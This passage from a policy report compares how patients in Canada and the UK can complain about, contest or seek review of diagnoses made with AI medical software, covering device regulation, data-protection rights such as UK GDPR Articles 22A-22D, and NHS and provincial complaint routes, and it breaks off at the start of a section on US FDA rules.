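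The word "exclusively" has a practical justification, because software now plays some part in a great many medical results and patients would soon ignore the notices if every such result came with one. But the word also means that a clinician's signature removes the patient's rights, even if the clinician would not have caught a mistake.

### Ontario's unfinished AI law and the lost federal bill

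Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, passed in November 2024, covers public-sector bodies, including public hospitals. Its cyber-security provisions came into force on 29 January 2025, but its AI provisions need a separate proclamation and regulations before they can bind hospitals.

Once in force, the AI provisions would require the bodies named in the regulations to publish information about their use of AI, set up an accountability framework and manage the risks. The regulations could also require a person to oversee a system. A patient might then learn that her hospital uses AI to read mammograms, which would be an improvement. But the Act gives her no right to know whether the software read her own mammogram, or to have someone look at it again.

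In June 2022 the federal government proposed a broader law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27. It would have imposed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025.

The bill probably would not have done much for patients who received a wrong diagnosis. In late 2023 the minister responsible proposed a list of high-impact uses that included health care but excluded the medical purposes that make software a device under the Food and Drugs Act, so mammography software would have stayed under Health Canada's rules. The bill's duties, like those in device law, were also owed mainly to the regulator.

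The government had not introduced a replacement by the end of 2025. In February 2026 the trade magazine Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) still described a "policy pause", which it attributed to the change of government and the appointment of Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. The magazine broadly favoured Health Canada's approach of issuing principles and guidance while watching how clinics use generative AI. That approach lets hospitals adopt useful tools sooner, but it leaves patients dependent on complaint systems that predate the tools.

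### Complaints that do not depend on AI

A patient can complain about a late or wrong diagnosis without knowing whether software was involved. The routes differ by province:

| Subject of the complaint | Ontario | Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| Care at a hospital | The hospital's patient relations office | A complaints commissioner, who has 45 days to give conclusions |
| The hospital's response | Patient Ombudsman | Québec Ombudsman |
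| A hospital doctor's care | The hospital, or the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario | A medical examiner, then a review committee |
| A doctor's professional conduct | College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, then the Health Professions Appeal and Review Board | The Collège des médecins du Québec |

The hospital is usually the best place to start because it has the images, can ask another radiologist to read them, and can find out what the software reported. A patient should ask for all three in writing, because a complaint that only alleges poor care may get her no more than a general apology. The hospital may agree to a new reading, but the complaint process does not entitle her to one.

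Either ombudsman can investigate how a hospital handled a complaint and recommend changes, but cannot award damages or force the hospital to make the changes. A recommendation can still help with a software problem, because when a hospital changes how its radiologists use an AI score, the change applies to all their patients.

An Ontario hospital must tell a patient about a *critical incident* even if the patient doesn't ask. A critical incident is an unintended event during treatment that causes death or serious harm and doesn't result mainly from the patient's illness or a known risk of the treatment. A missed cancer fits this definition poorly, because the hospital can say that the harm came from the cancer or that every screening programme misses some tumours.

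Ontario's health privacy law lets a patient ask a hospital to correct inaccurate information, but the hospital can refuse if the entry is a professional opinion given in good faith. A radiologist's report of a normal mammogram is that kind of opinion. The software's score arguably isn't a professional opinion, but a note that the software gave a low score is accurate even if the score was wrong. The patient can attach a statement of disagreement to her record and complain to the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner.

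*Colleges*, the bodies that license and discipline health professionals, look at whether the doctor acted properly. In Ontario, a college committee can caution a doctor, order more training or refer the case for discipline. A patient who disagrees with the committee's decision generally has 30 days to ask the Health Professions Appeal and Review Board to review it. This appeal concerns the college's handling of her complaint and cannot change her diagnosis.

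Several colleges have published advice on AI. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia, for example, holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI and expects them to be open with patients about relying on it. A patient whose doctor did not disclose using the software could cite such advice in a complaint, but would find it harder to show that the doctor should have overruled the software. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends doctors in legal cases, points out in *The medico-legal lens on AI use by Canadian physicians* that the reasoning behind an AI output may be unclear even when its accuracy is easy to measure. A committee may therefore know how often the software is right but not whether the doctor had good reason to doubt it in this patient's case.

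## United Kingdom: the MHRA's rules and guidance for AI medical devices

The MHRA leaves most checks on medical devices before sale to others. Manufacturers assess their own low-risk devices, and independent organisations assess the rest. Patients can report a device that went wrong to the MHRA, but device law gives them no way to have a diagnosis reviewed. In October 2026 the government accepted 44 recommendations from an expert commission, including some on telling patients about AI and on redress, but it has not yet turned them into rights that patients can use.

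### How device law treats diagnostic software

The main law in Great Britain is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. Northern Ireland applies newer EU regulations, which can put the same software in a higher risk class.

A program's legal status depends on its *intended purpose*, which is the use the maker states in the label, instructions and advertising. The intended purpose also determines the program's risk class and how much evidence the maker needs.

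The classes run from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Diagnostic software is usually in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", meaning it makes the diagnosis itself or supplies the decisive information for it. Most other software is in Class I. A program that marks suspected tumours on a mammogram would normally be in Class IIa, while one that gives a GP a list of conditions to consider may be in Class I.

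A device's class determines its *conformity assessment*, the check that it meets the legal requirements. For Class IIa and above, an *Approved Body*, an independent organisation authorised by the MHRA, must examine the maker's evidence. The maker of a Class I program does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and registers the product with the MHRA. Expert advisers noted in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) that nobody verifies the maker's statement of intended purpose at that point. In the AI Airlock, the MHRA and software companies test how the rules work on real products.

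The MHRA said in *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) that many AI products in Class I, the lowest class, would move to a higher class, so that makers could no longer sell them without an independent assessment. More than two years later, many AI products were still self-declared as Class I, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The MHRA now plans to begin consulting on classification in 2027.

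It will be hard to tell when software that writes ordinary sentences is making a diagnosis. The MHRA gives the example of a program that tells a user she appears to have iron deficiency anaemia. That looks more like a diagnosis than telling her that her haemoglobin is low, but either message might lead her to buy iron tablets.

HTN reports that the MHRA recently clarified that ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, isn't regulated as a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. But when Tortus AI tested TORTUS in the Airlock, about 39% of real-world notes showed signs of functions beyond the product's intended purpose with the safeguards off, and about 20% did with them on. If a program of this kind adds a diagnosis the doctor never made and the doctor doesn't notice, the patient's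 medical record will be wrong, and the program that caused the error may not be regulated as a medical device.

Manufacturers must also design devices for their intended users. The MHRA calls the interface between human and device a key risk for AI, so a company that makes mammography AI should consider whether a low score makes radiologists look less carefully. This duty covers only the design of the product, as does the three regulators' joint principle on how humans and AI perform together.

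### One sentence on contestability

In 2023 the UK government set out five principles for regulators to apply to AI within their existing powers. They cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and "contestability and redress". Under the last principle, people should be "able to contest an AI decision or outcome that is harmful" where appropriate. This extends to "impacted third parties", which would include a patient whose doctor used the software. But the principles are policy and do not create legal rights.

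In its 2024 paper, the MHRA described how it was applying the principles. It restated the fifth principle in a table and otherwise addressed it in one sentence, in a passage about software updates. That sentence was about predetermined change control plans, which Health Canada also uses to approve specified changes in advance. The MHRA wrote that the ability to monitor changes to a product would help with contestability and redress.

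Suppose a company updated its mammography software in May, and the new version scored faint tumours lower than the old one. A woman whose images went through the software in June would have a much better case if a record showed exactly what had changed and when. But the company would hold that record, and device law gives her no right to see it. A change plan also doesn't show her where to complain or require anyone to answer her.

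UK law still had no formal provisions on change plans while the second phase of the Airlock ran, from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA notes that draft amending regulations published in 2026 include such provisions, but only for products that an Approved Body oversees. The draft would leave out Class I software, which gets the least scrutiny before sale.

The MHRA also wrote that the existing regulations "map well" to the five principles. This is fair for safety and accountability, where makers already have extensive duties, but hard to accept for contestability. In the agency's defence, it had the equivalent of only about three full-time staff working on AI devices in 2024.

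### Yellow Cards and the 2025 surveillance rules

The Yellow Card scheme lets anyone report a concern to the MHRA about a medicine or a device, including one that uses AI. A patient can report without a doctor's support and without proof that the software caused the problem.

A Yellow Card report goes to the MHRA, whose staff can compare it with other reports, question the manufacturer and warn hospitals. The MHRA also has legal powers to stop the supply of an unsafe device or have it recalled. As in Canada, a single missed cancer is unlikely to prompt any of this, but a cluster of reports after an update might.

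The scheme cannot reopen a diagnosis, correct a medical record or award compensation, and a report to the MHRA does not count as a complaint to the hospital. A report is far more useful if it names the product and its version, which a patient will know only if the hospital has told her.

New regulations on post-market surveillance took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, about a year later than the MHRA had hoped. Manufacturers must now monitor devices in use more systematically. They have 15 days to report a serious incident to the MHRA, 10 days if someone died or suffered an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health.

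The definition of an incident suits diagnostic software fairly well. It covers indirect harm, which is the kind a wrong result usually causes, and user errors caused by the device's design. A screen layout that leads radiologists to overlook a warning could therefore be reportable even if the algorithm works as specified.

The rules work less well when software gets worse gradually. The MHRA acknowledges that the rules assume changes in performance will be distinct and noticeable, and that an identifiable incident typically triggers action. If a program's accuracy slips by a fraction of a percentage point each month, no single missed tumour will look unusual. The agency also concedes that it is unclear what makers should monitor in an AI system, how often, and what should count as a warning sign.

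### What the AI Airlock found about human oversight

Many makers rely on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes. In the second phase of the Airlock, which put seven products through tests or simulations, the MHRA concluded that treating this oversight as a "fixed" safety control may be inadequate. People may check software less as they get used to it being nearly always right.

TORTUS is the clearest example. Its precision score in real-world use was 0.989, meaning roughly one item in 90 was wrong. A doctor who reads many notes without finding an error has good reason to start skimming, and may then miss an important one. Workshop participants had the same concern about Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that drafts the summaries patients take home from hospital. They worried that staff might gradually review its drafts less thoroughly without anyone deciding that they should.

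The effect on patients could be large. Suppose software makes 10 serious errors in every 1,000 cases and clinicians catch 6 of them, leaving 4 that reach patients. If clinicians catch only 2 as they become familiar with the software, then 8 errors reach patients, twice as many as before, even though the software is as accurate as it was when the Approved Body assessed it.

A company might also reduce oversight on purpose. DeepX Health, which makes software for sorting skin lesions by their risk of cancer, explored whether a change plan could let it phase out clinicians' confirmation of the results. Although the algorithm might not change, the MHRA points out that removing the clinician could change the device's risks, its class and the assumptions behind its original assessment. A patient whose lesion the software had scored as harmless would lose the human review she may have assumed she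 was getting.

The evidence for this is weaker than the MHRA's conclusion might suggest. Participants predicted that clinicians would check less carefully, but the programme report contains no measurements of this, and DeepX took part only in simulations. The prediction is plausible, but controlled experiments on automation bias are a better test of it.

The participants suggested detecting a decline by recording how long clinicians spend on each output and how much they edit it. Both are indirect signs, since an experienced doctor may check a simple note properly in ten seconds. Still, such records could matter to a patient, because a radiologist who spent two seconds on a mammogram before accepting a low score would struggle to claim that she had reviewed it independently.

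TORTUS also showed why testing before sale isn't enough. It had two safeguards, one to remove invented content and one to stop users from manipulating the software. Both worked in a virtual environment. In real use, the first still worked, but the second made no significant difference because doctors in ordinary clinics rarely try to manipulate the software.

Human review isn't always the right standard for judging software. Octopath, a program that examines tissue slides for cancer, detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, and molecular staining suggested that many of these detections were real. A patient who insisted that a pathologist recheck such a result might get a less accurate answer. With note-taking software, clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. The MHRA therefore wants makers and regulators to compare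 AI with what clinicians actually achieve, and to consider how serious the errors are as well as how many.

The MHRA made 31 recommendations after this phase. Two of these, neither of them binding, are that the agency should publish guidance on how to show that human oversight is meaningful, and that makers, as part of their surveillance duties, should monitor whether it remains meaningful.

Participants liked the Airlock but complained that it had produced too little usable guidance, and some found the workshops too theoretical. The MHRA has responded with a third phase, which has three years of funding and is meant to inform its policies directly. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), this phase will focus on post-market surveillance and on managing devices throughout their life cycle.

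### The National Commission and the government's response

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. Alastair Denniston, an NHS eye doctor, chaired it, and his deputy was Henrietta Hughes, a GP who is also the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people, who broadly supported AI in healthcare provided it was safe, humans oversaw it and patients knew about it. It published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026.

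On 6 October the government accepted all of the National Commission's recommendations and set out initial next steps for each in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). A full roadmap, with deadlines and the body responsible for each recommendation, is due by spring 2027, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

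| Subject | Device law now | What the Commission recommended | Government commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to patients | No duty on hospitals to say they used AI | A "proportionate approach" to keeping patients informed | Accepted; roadmap by spring 2027 |
| Human oversight | Makers must design for safe use; no general duty on clinicians to check each result | Separate responsibilities for makers, providers, professionals and regulators | Accepted; roadmap by spring 2027 |
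| Complaints and reports | Yellow Card open to anyone; makers must report serious incidents | A better Yellow Card scheme and searchable safety information | Accepted; roadmap by spring 2027 |
| Redress | None for individual patients through the MHRA | Health department to bring organisations together to ensure access to redress | Accepted; roadmap by spring 2027 |
| Liability | Left to other law | Contracts that set out what makers and providers must each do | Accepted; roadmap by spring 2027 |
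| Staged authorisation | No general staged route for AI | Early use under close supervision, then fuller authorisation | To be "explored" |
| Classification | Many AI products self-declared as Class I | New rules on what counts as a device and in which class | Consultation from 2027 |
| Updates to software | Significant changes may need a new assessment | Advance approval of planned changes | Draft guidance by December 2026 |
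| Enforcement | Powers to stop supply or recall devices | Stronger powers, including financial penalties | Accepted; roadmap by spring 2027 |

The work scheduled first, on classification and updates, matters mostly to manufacturers. That order is defensible, because a company can't plan a product without knowing which rules apply to it. But a patient who wants to know whether software read her scan will have to wait at least until the roadmap is published to learn when she might be told.

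#### Notice and human oversight

Patients told the Commission that they wanted to know when AI was part of their care. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the result as a "new expectation to be informed", with a proportionate approach as AI becomes more common. An expectation is weaker than a right, and much depends on how "proportionate" is interpreted. Patients don't need to be notified that software arranged their appointments, but a program that scored a mammogram may have influenced the diagnosis, and Ploug and Holm would require the clinician to tell the patient every time.

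The press release reports what the public wants on human oversight but does not announce a new rule that a clinician must check every result. This leaves room for autonomous diagnosis where the evidence supports it, but a patient cannot tell from the announcement whether she could insist that a person review her result.

#### Complaints and safety information

The Commission wants people to be able to search for safety information about a specific AI device, including reports of adverse incidents. The proposal is modelled on the MHRA's existing database of suspected side effects from medicines. A woman whose cancer was missed could then check whether others had reported the same software. She would have to read the results with care, because a widely used product will attract more reports than a rarely used one even if it is safer.

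The MHRA has also published explainers for different groups. *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) describes how the recommendations could strengthen patients' opportunities to raise concerns, though no new complaints route has opened yet.

#### Redress and liability

The recommendation on redress comes closest to explaining what a patient can do after a wrong diagnosis. As HTN quotes it, the Department of Health and Social Care should convene healthcare organisations from across the UK to ensure that patients have access to redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected".

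The recommendation could help patients less than it appears to, because its wording resembles the test for negligence, under which a patient generally has to show that her care fell below a reasonable standard. If a careful radiologist relied on well-tested software in the normal way and both missed a tumour that was visible on the image, the care may well have been reasonable, and the recommendation would then not cover the patient. It also asks the department to bring organisations together, which the government can do without creating a new remedy.

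The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam (2026), welcomed the Commission's work but argued that public confidence depends on more than assurances. It said patients need to encounter certain things in practice, including "clear routes for redress if things go wrong".

Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends clinicians in legal cases, welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for errors they couldn't realistically have prevented. But she was disappointed that the report didn't recommend specific updates to the rules to address this, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Medical Protection thinks responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to control the risk, which in many cases would be the manufacturer.

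The Commission proposes sharing responsibility through contracts. When a manufacturer sells software to a hospital, the contract should set out each party's risk controls and regulatory commitments. This could settle some disputes in advance. For example, if the manufacturer had promised to check accuracy every month and didn't, the hospital would have a claim against it. But the patient isn't a party to that contract and would normally still bring her claim against the hospital.

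NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, also replied. Alongside the Commission's report, it published guidance on how its indemnity schemes apply when NHS organisations use AI. The guidance should reassure staff who worry about having to pay claims themselves, but it does not change what a patient has to prove.

#### Staged authorisation and enforcement

Under the staged system, selected hospitals would use a promising new model under tight limits while its maker gathered evidence for fuller authorisation. The Commission compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. HTN reports that these hospitals would need to show they were ready for AI. Supporters see the system as a way to get useful tools to patients sooner. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said that gaps in regulation had already kept AI from fulfilling its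 potential, and urged the government to act without delay.

The first patients could bear more of the risk. Close supervision would partly address this, and the TORTUS tests suggest that controlled testing in real hospitals may well be safer than a wide launch based on laboratory results. These patients would have an especially strong case for being told about the software and offered a human reading. The Commission recommended that the MHRA introduce the system, but according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), the government committed only to exploring it.

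The Commission wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers, including fines for manufacturers that break the rules. Fines would not compensate the patients involved, but they could be useful where a recall would be excessive, for instance if a company reported incidents late but its software was otherwise good.

Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the charity that was the Commission's research partner, said the "real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely. The Commission had anticipated this concern and recommended tools to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for a particular product, along with a shared collection of good practice. These measures will not increase the number of radiologists, and a hospital with too few will struggle to offer a second human reading even if the rules require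 one.

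## United Kingdom: data-protection rights and NHS complaints

UK data-protection law gives people one general right to contest automated decisions, including medical ones. The right applies only when no human had a meaningful part in the decision, so a patient normally lacks it if a radiologist used software to help read her scan. She can still complain to the NHS, seek a second opinion or report a doctor, whatever technology the hospital used.

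### From Article 22 to Articles 22A to 22D

The right comes from the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which still has its EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Until February 2026, Article 22 (reproduced by the law firm Fieldfisher in *Article 22*) gave people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation could take such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract, the law authorised it or the person had explicitly consented.

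The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with Articles 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026, the day the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, issued its *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. She adds that the new rules are not retroactive, so a decision made in January 2026 still falls under Article 22.

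The change affects hospitals less than most organisations. According to the official explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), Parliament dropped the old conditions for ordinary data but kept them for sensitive categories, including health data.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Such a decision is *significant* if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Anyone judging whether the human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics, including their health. A program that scores a mammogram for cancer risk is probably profiling the patient.

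Article 22B allows a solely automated decision that uses health data in only two situations:

- The patient has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision.
- The decision is necessary for a contract with the patient, or the law requires or authorises it, and there is also a substantial public interest in using the data.

Hospitals usually process health data under a separate provision for medical care, which is not enough here. Consent is also awkward for the NHS. *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026), the ICO's guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), advises public authorities to avoid relying on consent because people may feel they can't refuse.

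An NHS hospital would therefore probably rely on legal authority. Under the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), a general statutory or common-law power can be enough, even if no statute mentions automation. The hospital must show that automation is a reasonable and proportionate way to use that power, and meet one of 23 public-interest conditions. A private online clinic could argue that automated triage is necessary for its contract with a patient, but it would also need to meet a public-interest condition or, if it can't, get explicit consent.

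### What the patient can ask for

Article 22C requires four safeguards for every significant, solely automated decision. Suppose a man sends a hospital a photograph of a mole, and software scores it as low risk and discharges him.

The hospital must give him *information* about the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) interprets this as an explanation of his own result, which should include the factors that contributed to it. The hospital should tell him at the same time how to challenge the result. The Act's explanatory notes allow general notices, which might include a poster in the waiting room, but the ICO would not accept a poster as sufficient.

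He must be able to *make representations*. He could say that the mole has started to bleed, for example, and send a new photograph.

He can also obtain *human intervention*, the closest thing in UK law to a right to a human reading. A person reviews the decision and can change it. The ICO wants the reviewer to be suitably qualified, to have all the data that the software used and to consider any new evidence. In this case, that would probably mean a dermatologist looking at both photographs.

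Finally, he must be able to *contest* the decision through a process that the hospital has explained to him. The ICO expects people will often make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the decision in a single request.

The hospital must act on the request without undue delay and within a month, but can take two more months if the request is complex. Three months is a long time to wait if the mole is a melanoma, so he should see his GP as well. The hospital reviews its own decision, since Article 22C does not require an independent reviewer.

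These safeguards could help other patients too. The ICO wants organisations to track how often reviewers change a decision, because frequent changes may mean the software is performing badly.

### When human involvement is meaningful

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) has the most detailed account of what counts as meaningful. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
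- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks; and
- take into account the data behind the decision.

A person must review every decision about an individual before the organisation applies it. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some people's cases unreviewed. For example, a radiologist who looks at a sample of scans a week after the letters went out has not taken part in those decisions.

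The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The items in the list are all "should", although the ICO says organisations "must" make sure the involvement is active and not a token gesture. A hospital that misses one item has not automatically broken the law, but it would have to explain the omission.

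The text is also still a draft. The ICO's consultation page (2026) gives the dates as 31 March to 29 May 2026. The guidance timetable on the ICO's *Technology* page scheduled the final version for "Winter 2026". The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November, still called the guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". By then a new Information Commission had replaced the ICO, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026). According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the regulator will withdraw the older guidance only once the new text is final.

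A statutory code of practice will follow the guidance. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) explains that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write the code, which the firm expected before the end of the year. That looks optimistic, since Rijo reports that the ICO was collecting evidence until 20 November. The code will have more legal weight than the guidance because the ICO takes it into account when enforcing the law.

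Ministers could settle some of the uncertainty by making regulations under Article 22D, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The regulations could protect patients whose results a clinician approved without looking, or exclude those patients from the safeguards.

### Three ways to use the same software

A patient's rights may depend on which hospital treats her. A health minister said in January 2026 that individual NHS organisations decide whether to adopt AI tools, including tools for automated decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Department of Health and Social Care*, 2026).

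| How the hospital uses the software | Solely automated? | Right to contest under Article 22C? |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist reads every scan with AI marks on it | Almost certainly not | No |
| A clinician approves AI results in bulk | Probably, for results that nobody examined | Probably, but the hospital could dispute it |
| Software discharges low-risk patients with no clinician | Yes | Almost certainly |

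**A radiologist reads every scan.** The radiologist sees the image as well as the software's marks, can disagree with them, and decides before the patient gets her letter. This easily meets the ICO's criteria for meaningful review, even if the radiologist makes a mistake. The woman whose mammogram was misread therefore has no right under Article 22C. She would struggle to prove that the radiologist simply deferred to the score, as she would under Quebec's similar law.

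Suppose software reports 200 chest X-rays as normal. A doctor opens 20 of the images, agrees with the software, and approves all 200 reports at once. Under the ICO's approach, only the 20 patients whose images she opened had meaningful human involvement. The other 180 should have the right to contest the decision, even though a doctor's name may be on every report.

The answer is less clear if the doctor spends five seconds on each patient, looking at, for example, a thumbnail and a one-line summary. She has the authority to change the result, but it is doubtful that she has properly considered the data behind it. Neither the Act nor the draft sets a minimum review time or specifies how much of the record a reviewer must open. The ICO's emphasis on profiling helps the patient, because a reviewer who sees only a risk score has little basis for questioning it.

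The hospital first judges whether human involvement was meaningful, and it has an incentive to say yes, because it then does not have to give patients any of the safeguards. Those patients would get no notice, so they are unlikely to learn there was anything to dispute. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. But the ICO wants organisations to record how a human took part in each decision, which would make a false claim easier to expose.

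Government policy could accidentally make this worse. In a December 2025 answer, another health minister told Parliament that NHS safeguards would include keeping decisions under human oversight (Parallel Parliament, *Medical Records*, 2025). A hospital might respond by adding a quick approval step to an automated service. Patients could then get a poor review before the decision and lose their right to a proper one afterwards.

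If software discharges low-risk patients and no clinician takes part, the decision is solely automated. It is also very likely to be significant, because the ICO includes access to medical interventions among the effects to consider. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives a similar example of automated decision-making, in which a hospital uses software to sort incoming patients by urgency without meaningful human involvement. Sending a patient home affects access to care at least as much as moving her down a queue.

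The ICO says an organisation that can't tell in advance which people a decision will significantly affect should apply the safeguards to everyone. A hospital is in that position because it doesn't know which of its low-risk patients are really ill, so it can't leave out the safeguards on the ground that discharging a healthy person has no significant effect. The ICO also accepts that software applying a simple human rule, such as which payment cards a shop takes, isn't making a decision of its own. A cancer score is different because the software has to evaluate the patient's data to produce it, so a hospital would be less convincing if it argued that people made the decision when they chose the score below which patients go home.

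Even when the patient has the right, the hospital must satisfy Article 22B for the discharge to be lawful, and the software must meet the MHRA's rules for medical devices.

### Access to records and enforcement

Some data-protection rights apply no matter how the hospital made its decision. Any patient can make a *subject access request* for a copy of her personal data, which would normally include her images, the radiologist's report and any AI score that the hospital kept. The hospital usually has a month to reply and only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. For the woman with the missed cancer, this may be the most useful right in the UK GDPR, because she could find out whether software was involved before deciding what to complain about.

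She can also ask the hospital to correct inaccurate data. As in Ontario, however, a radiologist's mistaken opinion will usually stay in the record, perhaps with a note beside it.

If a hospital refuses a request or fails to provide the safeguards, the patient can first complain to the hospital. The ICO said organisations would need a procedure for data-protection complaints from 19 June 2026, and they have 30 days to acknowledge a complaint. The patient can then complain to the ICO, which can order the hospital to comply and impose large fines but can't change a diagnosis. Only a court can award compensation for a breach.

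Complaining to the regulator, the ICO, may not achieve much. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics had accused the ICO of "ignoring" thousands of complaints and threatened legal action.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that gaps between regulators would leave some people harmed by AI without redress. It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

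### Routes that do not depend on the technology

Most patients with a wrong diagnosis will use the ordinary NHS routes. These are the ones in England:

| Route | Who decides | What they can do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS complaint | The hospital or practice, or the body that paid for the care | Explain, apologise, arrange a new reading, change practice | Acknowledgement in 3 working days; an explanation if there is no full reply within 6 months |
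| Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | The ombudsman | Recommend an apology, a payment or changes | No fixed limit; an investigation can take many months |
| Duty of candour | The provider; the Care Quality Commission enforces it | Provider must give an account and apologise; the Commission can prosecute | As soon as reasonably practicable |
| Second opinion | A GP or consultant decides on the referral; another doctor gives the opinion | Make a new diagnosis or recommend treatment | No fixed limit; depends on waiting times |
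| Martha's Rule | A critical care team | Review an inpatient urgently and advise on treatment | Available day and night |
| Professional regulator | The regulator's case examiners or a tribunal | Warn, restrict, suspend or strike off | Often many months |

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own complaints procedures and ombudsmen. In Wales, NHS bodies can offer compensation themselves in smaller claims where they accept legal liability.

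#### Complaints and the ombudsman

A patient normally has 12 months to make an NHS complaint, starting from the event or from when she learned of the problem. The later starting point matters for a missed cancer, which may not be discovered for a year or more. As in Canada, she can ask for any AI score and a new reading of the images. She is not entitled to the new reading, but the hospital would struggle to investigate a missed tumour properly without one.

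If she is unhappy with the reply, she can go to the ombudsman, normally within a year of becoming aware of the problem. The ombudsman is independent of the NHS and can ask an outside clinician to look at the images, so this is the best free route to an independent review. It can't force hospitals to follow its recommendations, but they usually do. It usually won't take a case if the patient could reasonably go to court instead, so someone who mainly wants substantial compensation may have to bring a negligence claim.

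#### The duty of candour

The duty of candour applies even if the patient hasn't complained. The hospital must tell her about an unintended or unexpected incident in her care that appears to have caused at least moderate harm, give her a truthful account of the facts it knows, and apologise. Those facts arguably include the low score the software gave her mammogram, if the hospital knows about it, though the duty doesn't mention AI.

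A missed cancer does not always trigger the duty. The NHS breast screening programme in England reviews the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers and classes each original reading as satisfactory, satisfactory with learning points, or unsatisfactory. The duty normally applies to unsatisfactory readings. A woman whose tumour was barely visible may therefore get no apology, but she can still ask what the review found.

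#### Second opinions and Martha's Rule

NHS patients have no legal right to a second opinion, but doctors rarely refuse to arrange one. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, requires them to respect a patient's right to seek one. A second opinion is often the fastest way to correct a diagnosis because nobody has to prove a mistake. The patient could ask the new doctor to read the images before seeing the software's results, so that the same software error does not influence both readings.

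Martha's Rule lets hospital inpatients, their families and staff ask a separate critical care team for a rapid review if the patient's condition is getting worse. It is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after doctors failed to act on her family's concerns. If monitoring software rated a feverish child in hospital as low risk and her parents disagreed, they could call the critical care team without having to challenge the software. The rule would not help a woman at home who had received a reassuring mammogram letter, because she is not an inpatient.

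#### Professional regulators

The General Medical Council applies its ordinary professional standards to AI, so doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make with it, even if they approve 200 results without looking at them. They must also work within their competence and give patients the information they need to make decisions.

The GMC considers whether a doctor is fit to practise, and a single missed tumour will seldom raise enough doubt about that. It does not normally investigate events more than five years old, and it cannot order a new reading or compensation. Radiographers also read many NHS mammograms, and complaints about them go to a different regulator, the Health and Care Professions Council. A patient may need to ask the hospital who read her images to find out which regulator to complain to.

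## United States: the FDA's rules for AI-enabled medical software

The FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless an exemption applies, and the main exemption depends on human review. If a doctor can check the reasons for a program's advice, and the program meets three other conditions, its maker can sell it without asking the FDA. Programs that analyse scans don't qualify, so the software in the missed-cancer case is a device. Device law gives the patient some protection before her mammogram and a way to report a fault afterwards, but it doesn't let her appeal the result, and the appeals in FDA law are mostly for manufacturers.

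### Four conditions for staying outside device law

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Clinical decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

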